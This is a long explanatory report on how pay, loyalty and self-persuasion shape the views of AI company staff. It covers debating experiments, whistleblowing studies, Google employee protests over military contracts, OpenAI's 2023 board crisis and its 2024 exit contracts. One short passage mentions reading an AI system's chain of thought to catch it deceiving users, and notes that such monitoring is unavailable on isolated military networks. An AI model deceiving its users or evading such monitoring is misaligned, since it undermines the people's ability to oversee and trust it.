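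Schwardmann and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, among 473 competitors from 58 countries at four international debating tournaments. The organisers assigned sides at random, and competitors had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate began, the researchers asked competitors three things: how likely relevant facts were to be true, how likely their side was to win the debates on the same motion in other rooms, and how they would divide money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion. The researchers paid for accuracy on the first two questions and actually donated some of the money on the third.

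After fifteen minutes of preparation, the two sides' beliefs about the facts differed by 7 percentage points, with each side favouring the facts that helped its case, and their confidence in the proposition differed by 6. An hour of debate barely changed these gaps, which were then 5 and 8 points, although competitors could list more arguments for the other side than before. The effect on donations was too small to detect before the debate and modest afterwards.

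Several other results bear on AI companies:

- **Accuracy.** Raising the prize for a correct answer from €5 to €50 had no clear effect, even though self-persuasion cost competitors about €2 in expected winnings at the higher prize.
- **Experience.** The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among the more experienced debaters and 10 among the rest, but experience did nothing for overconfidence in their own side.
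- **Awareness.** The adjudicators, themselves experienced debaters, predicted the effect fairly well. Knowing about it had not made it go away.
- **Performance.** Competitors whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side got higher scores, so sincere belief seems to make people more persuasive.

The effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation for facts and confidence. Averaged over all three questions, it was about a fifth of what earlier laboratory studies had found, and it varied a good deal from one motion to another. The competitors were mostly students arguing about a topic they had just been given. Most of the effect was still there the next day, but the tournaments lasted only two days, so nobody knows whether it would have grown or faded over months.

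A 7-point gap near the middle of the scale means that one side's odds are about 1.3 times the other's. With the same change in odds, someone who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% would say about 9% after preparing to argue that AI is safe, and about 11% after preparing to argue that it is dangerous. Disagreements about AI risk are usually far larger than that. For self-persuasion to explain them, years at a company would have to shift beliefs much more than 15 minutes at a tournament did. They might, since a job keeps reminding people which side they are on. During the debates, competitors' political differences over the facts shrank, while the differences due to their assigned sides mostly persisted. The researchers suspect that debating kept reinforcing those sides.

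### Stock options, rewards and the exposure of fraud

Staff who privately see a problem may still not report it. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies use stock options to keep ordinary employees quiet. Financial misreporting usually inflates the share price, so an employee with options profits as long as nobody exposes it. According to Fortune (2017), the sample was 663 companies that faced litigation for misreporting between 1996 and 2011.

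CFO reports that during the misreporting, these companies granted ordinary staff options worth an average of 2.49% of their outstanding shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that were not misreporting. Among the misreporting companies, those that escaped whistleblowing had granted 2.44%, which was 78% more than the 1.37% granted by those that a whistleblower exposed. Fortune reports that the rate of option grants at the misreporting companies fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped, as one would expect if managers had been buying silence.

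There are other plausible explanations. A fast-growing company may grant many options and also have accounts that few employees understand. Large option holdings could also keep employees from suspecting fraud, which would be motivated reasoning rather than silence, and the figures are consistent with either. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". The sample also leaves out fraud that never led to litigation, so if options sometimes hide fraud completely, the true effect could be larger than measured.

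Stock could also encourage reporting, because unchecked fraud eventually destroys the company's value. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents this argument and the evidence against it, including a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman which found that unrestricted stock discouraged whistleblowing. The effect probably depends on when people can sell. If Ruth could sell all her shares next month, she would gain most by keeping quiet until then. If she had to hold them for four years, the problem would probably come out before she could sell, and reporting it early might save some of their value. But if she had to wait because the shares hadn't vested, she would also have more to lose if she were fired.

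In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed them. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that came out through someone outside management, more than auditors or the financial regulator did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

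Their most useful comparison is between health care and other industries. Health care fraud often involves government money, and American law lets whistleblowers keep a share of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways besides the reward, and fraud against a government programme may be easier for staff to see. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that many employees elsewhere know about fraud and don't report it.

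### Loyalty and the fear of speaking up

Employees may also protect a company because they feel that they belong to it. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell tested this with two surveys of working people in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010). They asked how strongly people identified with their employer and whether they would do things such as misrepresent the truth to make it look good. Among people who believed firmly in returning favours, those who identified more strongly with their employer were more willing to do such things. The employees who are most grateful to a company may therefore be the most likely to cover for it.

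The surveys relied on what people said they would do, and they don't show that loyalty made people willing to do it. An employee of an AI company may also be loyal to something other than the company. Someone who joined to reduce AI risk might identify with that cause, or with colleagues who share it, and feel obliged to object when the company departs from it.

Research on employee silence describes a more ordinary reason for saying nothing. Elizabeth Morrison's review *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014) emphasises that people consider whether speaking up is safe and whether it will do any good. In interviews that Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin published in 2003, about 85% of 40 employees recalled a time when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as troublemakers. These employees had ordinary office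 jobs and did not hold millions in shares, so silence at an AI company may owe less to its unusual pay than outsiders assume.

Some AI engineers do not consider the harm their responsibility. Widder and Nafus, in *Dislocated accountabilities in the AI supply chain* (2023), interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer, partly because each worked on one component of a system that others would finish and sell. This is closer to indifference than to rationalisation, although a narrow view of one's job is also convenient. The interviews can't show how common the attitude is at frontier companies, where many staff took their jobs because of what the finished system might do.

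### What applies to researchers at AI companies

In all the experiments on belief, answers could be checked against a judge's award, an expert valuation or a fact, yet participants were still biased. Babcock and colleagues explain that litigants could learn about their own bias only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than they expected, and even then they might blame the judges. With AI risk, no court or audit will soon provide that kind of feedback by showing who was right.

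Experienced debaters were less biased about specific facts but just as overconfident about the strength of their side. By analogy, technical expertise should make AI staff fairly reliable on questions that the next few months will settle, such as how well a new model will write code. Their employment should distort their views more on whether the company does more good than harm, where there is no result to check. This is only a prediction, but researchers could test part of it by comparing the forecasts of staff and equally skilled outsiders on both kinds of question.

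A survey that only compared risk estimates in industry and academia would be much less informative. In the earlier example of a company that attracts only people who put the risk below 8%, hiring alone lowered the average estimate from 10% to 5.4%. Self-persuasion on the scale seen in the debating tournaments would lower an estimate of 10% to about 9%. A large gap between industry and academia would therefore be easier to explain by selection than by self-persuasion, unless the survey followed the same people over time.

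Staff opinions about rules for their own industry deserve particular caution. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflicts of Interest* describes research that found motivated bias in how both physicians and financial planners judged conflict-of-interest policies. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, got the idea from doctors' objections to a new hospital policy, and wondered whether the objections would sound as ridiculous if they concerned a different field. AI staff could test their own argument against a safety rule by asking whether they would accept it from a drug company or an airline. Loewenstein concluded that professionals should help to draft such rules, but not alone.

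The studies of fraud are harder to apply to AI companies. An accountant who finds false sales figures knows they are false, and investigators can later confirm it. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may be objecting to a lawful decision, and colleagues may read the same evidence differently. Money recovered from a fraud can also fund a whistleblower's reward, but preventing a catastrophe produces no such money. The incentives that seem to help expose health care fraud would therefore need a different design at AI companies, perhaps one that pays people for reporting a broken safety commitment before any harm occurs.

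## Google staff protests over military work, 2018 to 2026

Google gave up a military contract in 2018 after thousands of its employees objected. Employees have protested against its military work several times since, sometimes with the support of very senior colleagues, but have never won as much.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI. Google joined in September 2017 as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Someone leaked an internal email early in 2018, and the news site Gizmodo published the story in March. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in company emails that The Intercept (2018) obtained, Google's business developers expected $15 million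 at first and eventually $250 million a year.

Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures by April 4, and Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 by mid-May. TechSpot later put the total above 4,600. About a dozen people resigned, though TechSpot counted at least 13. One of them told Gizmodo of growing disappointment with how the company was treating people's concerns.

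On June 1 Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She gave a business reason, saying that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). A week later Google published its AI principles, in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a former research scientist at Google's main AI lab, credits the principles with leading the company to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later that year.

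The Pentagon did not give up Maven. Palantir, a defence software company, took over the work, and the programme grew.

### Gebru's departure and the end of the weapons pledge

In December 2020 many employees protested over Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who co-led its Ethical AI team. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if it refused. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

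Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. She had also just emailed colleagues a sharp criticism of how the company treated women and minorities, and Google cited that email when it ended her employment. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work, that her team had sent it for review only a day before the deadline, and that she had chosen to leave when Google would not meet her terms. Gebru and Dean largely agree on who wrote what, but disagree on whether a conditional offer to leave counts as resigning.

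Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused and promised a review, but she did not return. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

Google meanwhile returned to military work. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and later supplied its Gemini models to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google and Amazon also held Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to Israel's government. Ariel Koren, a marketing manager who led opposition to Nimbus, told Fortune (2022) that soon after she spoke up, Google gave her 17 days to agree to move to São Paulo or lose her job. Google denied retaliating,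 and the American labour board dismissed her case after investigating. Google fired about 50 people in April 2024 over sit-ins against Nimbus. A judge has since let former employees pursue a claim that the firings were unlawful retaliation, according to Bloomberg's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025).

The protests then reached Google DeepMind, the London-based lab that builds Gemini. In May 2024 about 200 of its employees, some 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google instead removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Several hundred employees signed a petition to restore them, according to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) by Foxglove, a British campaign group supporting an engineer who helped to organise the petition. The engineer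 handed out flyers and posters about Gaza, was dismissed in autumn 2025, and is now suing Google for unfair dismissal. Foxglove gives only the engineer's side of the case, which a tribunal has yet to decide.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

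Employees of Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic in an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that almost 400 of the first 450 signers worked at Google, and Fortune (2026) reported that the total was close to 900 by March 10. The letter addressed the same problem that Ruth and Omar faced, since each company could refuse more safely if the other did too. OpenAI instead announced its own deal almost at once, on the day of Anthropic's deadline.

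Turner had meanwhile settled on a different plan, which was to concentrate on Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and co-leader of Gemini. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought a hundred ordinary engineers quitting would not trouble Google, but losing one irreplaceable person might. A coalition of several star employees seemed fragile, because Google could offer the most senior member a retention bonus of, say, $15 million, and the rest would lose their nerve. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract terms and sent them to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed them to two senior policy staff. They never gave Turner an assessment. Other senior managers said throughout March that Google would not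 sign an "all lawful use" deal.

On April 27 more than 560 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, arguing that Google could not see or stop misuse on secret networks. About two fifths of them worked in the AI division (The Irish Times, *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, 2026), and more than 20 were directors or vice presidents (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). News that Google had signed a contract for such work came out within about a day. The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But according to legal experts interviewed for Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), this wording does not bind the Pentagon, and Google must adjust its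 safety filters on request.

Turner resigned, knowing of only one other person who had left over the deal. Turner mentions no punishment for the petition or for writing directly to executives. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned over Google's military contracts in October and urged her colleagues to "stay human".

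Others tried to unionise. In April, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of asking Google for recognition. Google pointed out that its staff as a whole had held no vote. On November 12 two unions asked a British arbitration body to order a ballot, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported. A union official accused managers of treating the request as a formality, while Google said it had acted in good faith. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected about 1,200 people to be covered and said the organisers' aims included a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Such a right would let someone like Ruth object without working out how many colleagues would join her.

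### The case for military work

Hassabis defended the change to the principles by saying the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. He said several companies now offered frontier models, and American technology companies had a duty to help defend their country. According to TechSpot, he told staff at a meeting in January 2026 that it made sense to support elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. After the April letter, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that working with governments on national security "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (quoted in techyes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*).

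If China's armed forces use advanced AI and America's best AI companies refuse to help the US military, their refusal could make war more likely or an American defeat worse. Voters might also object if a company's staff decided what an elected government's army may use. Refusing all classified work, as the letter demanded, would have ruled out missile defence and the protection of military networks as well as the uses the signers feared. Turner signed the letter but thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

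The argument supports working with the military more clearly than it supports this contract. Google could have offered to allow defensive uses but not autonomous targeting, as Turner proposed, although the Pentagon would probably have rejected those terms. Deferring to the law also means less here because, as Platformer points out, no American statute governs autonomous weapons, so "all lawful use" permits almost anything.

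Hassabis had signed the same 2018 pledge as Dean, and his views moved towards Google's commercial interest, as one would expect if he were rationalising. But he cited public events that could have changed anyone's mind. A fairer test is whether people who made similar commitments but had no stake in Google changed their views in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, criticised the company's reversal in 2025, but one former employee is too small a sample to support a conclusion.

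The public defence came almost entirely from managers, so it is hard to know what supportive staff thought. One organiser claimed "almost total consensus" against the deal inside DeepMind, but only about 225 of the several thousand people in the AI division had signed the April letter when it went to Pichai. The others may have agreed with Google, been afraid to sign or, as one researcher told Nolan, never heard of the letter.

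### Why the later protests achieved less

The table compares three of the protests, counting only signers who worked at Google. The shares are rough calculations based on the total workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at the time.

| Protest | Signers | Share of workforce | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Over 4,600 | 5% | Cancel one contract and ban weapons work | Contract lapsed; Google made the pledge |
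| Gebru, 2020 | Nearly 2,700 | 2% | Explain the decision on her paper | Apology and a review |
| Classified work, 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.5% | Refuse all classified work | Google signed |

Support for the protests in 2026 was about a tenth as broad as in 2018. Fear and poor communication among staff probably explain some of the fall. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees' position, and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The labour market explains less of the fall among AI researchers, who could easily find other work. Turner, for example, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and left without another job.

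The protesters of 2018 were not especially hard to replace either, and a dozen resignations hardly mattered to a company of Google's size. Greene herself attributed Google's retreat to bad publicity. OpenAI's experience in 2026 also suggests that publicity matters. After staff protests and a customer boycott, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called its Pentagon deal "sloppy" and set out to renegotiate parts of it. Google's deal attracted less attention, although experts thought its terms weaker. It is unclear whether a star employee could have stopped it, because nobody is known to have threatened to leave beforehand. Dean left in August without publicly linking his departure to the deal.

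By 2026 Google had more reason to accept a military contract, because it had much more government business to protect and Anthropic's treatment had shown what could happen to a company that refused. The value of the contract explains little. Deals like Google's were worth up to $200 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, which is less than the $250 million a year Google had once hoped to earn from Maven.

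The demand to refuse all classified work was as clear as the 2018 demand to cancel Maven, and Turner's 25 pages were more precise than both, so vagueness was not the problem either. But the 2018 demand was easier to grant, because Google could wait for a contract to run out. Refusing the work would also have achieved less in 2026, when OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms.

Government pressure and competition therefore seem to explain more than the labour market does, but they can't explain everything. Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, so its leaders had already decided they wanted this work.

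The 2018 victory did have lasting effects. In March 2026 some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out of Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed that in February Google had also left a $100 million contest to build controls for drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Its official reason was a lack of resources.

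### From weapons to AI risk

These protesters objected to what people might do with Google's AI, and few mentioned losing control of it. Liguori said she was leaving over present practices. The two concerns also overlap. One way to catch an AI system deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner warns that Google's staff cannot do this on an isolated military network, and that by default nobody else there will be trained to do it.

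Protest over AI risk should be harder than protest over Maven in at least two ways. Google could drop Maven and keep nearly all its business, but a company that stopped training frontier models would give up its main product. The harm from AI is also harder to demonstrate than the harm from drones, which were already known to kill people.

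## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023 nearly every employee of OpenAI threatened to resign unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed. The board gave way within five days. No protest at Google had the support of anything close to that share of its staff, but the OpenAI staff weren't objecting to what their company was doing about AI risk.

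The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company behind ChatGPT. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The directors could therefore dismiss Altman without asking investors, including Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion.

Much of the best evidence about that week comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The jury found for OpenAI on May 18, 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but it didn't have to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman or why the staff had wanted him back.

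### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday, November 17, the board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). The Guardian names the four directors as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, founder of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a director at a Georgetown University research centre. In a statement reproduced in Neuron Makers' *The Blip*, they said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example.

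Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit that evening. On Sunday Altman went to the company's headquarters to negotiate his return, but the board refused and appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there (this sequence is from Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*).

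The staff letter began circulating the same day. Its signatories told the directors that they were incapable of overseeing OpenAI and demanded that they resign, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and appoint new independent directors. According to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft if the board refused, which did not commit them to leaving.

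The reported number of signatures rose quickly:

| Source | Signatures | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* | Nearly 500 | Over 700 |
| Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) | At least 725 | About 770 |
| The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) | 747 by the end of Monday | 770 |

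By the last count, 97% of the workforce had signed the letter. The Associated Press saw a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever signed three days after voting for the dismissal. Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had first chosen to replace Altman, also signed.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced Altman's return. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and that Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined it. D'Angelo stayed on the board.

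The directors had still not explained themselves. In her first interview, in December, Toner accused a company lawyer of using an "intimidation" tactic on her (Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She gave her first long public account on a podcast the following May, accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune (2024)). In 2026 she testified that the board had fired Altman for "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, not for any single act (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, an example of how little the board knew (Robertson and Lopatto (2026)).

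Sutskever's sworn testimony helps explain the secrecy. At the other directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The secrecy may have been sensible, but it meant that nobody prepared the staff, whom Sutskever had not expected to feel strongly either way. He told the jury that his fellow directors had rushed, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice (WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

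Altman answered, also under oath, that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### What the share sale was worth

When the board fired Altman, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy OpenAI employees' shares in a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. Staff stood to make a lot of money, and the sale could have closed as early as December (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price (The Loadstar, quoting The Information).

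After Altman's return, The Information reported that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. Nobody has published what individual employees stood to receive. If the 770 current staff had split the full $1 billion equally, each would have received roughly $1.3 million. If former employees and other investors had sold half the shares, the average for current staff would have been roughly $650,000.

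The price mattered almost as much as whether the sale happened. HRKatha puts OpenAI's April 2023 valuation at about $28 billion, a third of the November figure.

| Estimated cash per current employee | Current staff sell all the shares | Current staff sell half |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at $86 billion | $1,300,000 | $650,000 |
| Same shares sold at $28 billion | $420,000 | $210,000 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 |

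On these assumptions, the average employee could have lost between about $440,000 and $1.3 million in cash because of the crisis. The typical employee probably had less at stake, because early staff held far more shares than recent ones, and someone hired that autumn may have had nothing to sell. But the estimate leaves out the shares that staff meant to keep, which would also have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

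The sums were large even for well-paid people. A Bloomberg report, reposted by the blogger plawiuk (2023), described OpenAI engineers earning $800,000 a year. At that rate, $1.3 million was more than a year and a half's pay. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead at the same valuation, and staff got an extra month, until January 5, to decide whether to sell.

Moving to Microsoft might have replaced some of this money. Nadella testified that hiring Altman, his leadership team and the staff could have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That is about $32 million for each of 770 people, although the leaders would surely have taken much of it. Employees didn't have that figure in 2023. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, but sources told Business Insider that the assurance was only verbal, in another report that plawiuk reposted.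 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who joined Salesforce instead.

A purely selfish employee would therefore have had good reason to sign. Altman's return offered the best chance of saving the share sale, and a job at Microsoft was a tolerable second choice.

### Other reasons to sign

Few people say they signed something for the money, so the absence of such statements proves little. Sutskever denied under oath that he had been concerned about losing his equity that weekend. He told the jury in 2026 that his stake was worth roughly $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026). He may well have been right about his motives, but someone who was rationalising would give the same answer just as sincerely.

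Employees' statements that week mostly expressed loyalty to the people they worked with. Chelsea Voss, posting as chelseavoss (2023), said she felt safe speaking her mind to the leadership and chose "to continue building with these excellent leaders". Noam Brown, a research scientist, insisted that everyone at OpenAI was united and that this was "not a civil war". Such loyalty is easy to believe in a young company where people had worked long hours together on a product that had just become world famous.

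But staff could sign the letter without trusting Altman or endorsing his conduct. Murati signed it, yet Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as testifying that he had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo came from her.

Staff were angry that the board had removed a successful chief executive and offered one sentence of explanation. In a post quoted by Reason, an employee who uses the name "roon" complained of "the total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions". Nadella, who also failed to get a clear answer from the directors, called the affair "amateur city".

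While the board stayed silent, Altman's side gave employees its own account. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". This is second-hand, and the calls may have persuaded only people who were already furious. Still, most employees had picked a side by Monday night, before the evidence against Altman became public. The lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues suggests that people judge evidence less fairly if they see it after taking a side. The board's own choices were largely to blame for employees taking sides before they saw the evidence.

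Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign the letter, has described pressure to do so. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not do enough to make the new board independent. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. Mowshowitz found the stated grounds weak and suspected that not signing had counted against Aschenbrenner, though there is no proof of this.

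In her 2024 podcast interview, Toner argued that staff were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. In his memo, Sutskever also alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman feedback. Sutskever testified that he had not thought to check Murati's account with the other people it named.

Even a slight fear of being pushed out could have led many of the later signers to add their names. Suppose Ruth, with her $1 million in unvested shares, worked at OpenAI and privately sided with the board. Once 700 colleagues had signed, her own signature would change almost nothing. If she saw a 5% chance that a returning Altman would push her out for abstaining, not signing would cost her $50,000 on average. Signing would cost her nothing, since the letter did not bind her to leave. The last two hundred or so names are therefore much weaker evidence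 of what people thought than the first five hundred.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the clearest account of signing for the sake of the mission. She told the jury that she signed only because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She therefore signed a threat to leave for Microsoft while hoping that nobody would carry it out. Her reasoning is a version of the replacement argument.

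Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing sides. On the Monday he wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*), which sounded as though he had changed his mind about Altman. But in later testimony he stood by the criticisms in the memo. He said he had backed Altman's return because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

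Sutskever testified that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, Toner answered, in effect, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer follows from the nonprofit's stated purpose, which was to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company, but many employees found it outrageous. If the researchers had all gone to Microsoft, however, the same work would have continued with no nonprofit above it, so Campbell's worry was a serious objection to Toner's position. The directors also discussed letting Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, according to CTech, but that proposal soon failed.

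### How much power the staff had

The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the company was worth little without its researchers. As Hirschman's account would predict, their objections had more force because they threatened to leave. The thousand people who signed at Google in 2026 made no such threat.

Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to quit believable. Unlike Ruth and Omar, OpenAI's staff all had jobs waiting, with the same boss and the same colleagues. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Staff who wanted a company to slow down could not count on a rich rival for such an offer.

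Microsoft also had a say in choosing the new board. WIRED reports that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and rejected at least two. One of the 14 was Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business during the Maven protests. Microsoft's technology chief responded with a "strong, strong no", according to messages published by GeekWire. Nadella described his input as suggestions, and Taylor testified that the outgoing board formally appointed the new one. But Nadella acknowledged proposing mostly general business leaders, because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell, who had signed the letter to protect the mission, later worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. She left in 2024, after OpenAI decided to dissolve her team.

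Someone who cared only about money would have signed the letter, and so would someone who cared only about their colleagues, or who sincerely thought OpenAI was safer intact. Any of these motives could have produced the 97% figure, so the letter doesn't show that the staff put their shares before the mission. The testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Campbell shows that a nearly unanimous petition can include people with serious reservations about the man it supports, but it doesn't show how many others had doubts.

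Money would look less important if new employees with no shares to sell had signed as early and as often as those with millions at stake, though newcomers would still have had future pay to protect. Nobody has published the order of signatures alongside employees' shareholdings. A letter with 747 names would also have been much better evidence of loyalty or conviction if the board had waited until the share sale closed in the new year, when many employees would already have had their cash. The directors may have felt unable to wait, since Sutskever believed that Altman would stop them if he found out.

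## OpenAI's exit contracts and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. These contracts undermined much of the evidence former employees could have given about what OpenAI's staff really thought.

### What departing staff signed

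OpenAI's staff held their equity as units in a company called Aestas, under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which Altman signed. A quarter of the units vested after one year and the rest month by month over the next three years. People who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". If they didn't, they lost all their units, including the vested ones, and had to repay money the units had already earned them.

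A release of claims is normally just a promise not to sue. Employees who read the 2023 agreement had little reason to expect a ban on criticism, although it let the company settle the wording later. A release that OpenAI (2024) used for departing staff had these terms, among others:

| Clause | What the employee accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps vested units in return for signing |
| 5 | May give information to government agencies, but gives up any money that results |
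| 10 | Keeps the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
| 11 | After a breach, owes damages and legal costs, and may have to hand back the units |
| 14 | Makes no "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to anyone in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation |
| 24 | Signs within seven days, or the agreement is void |

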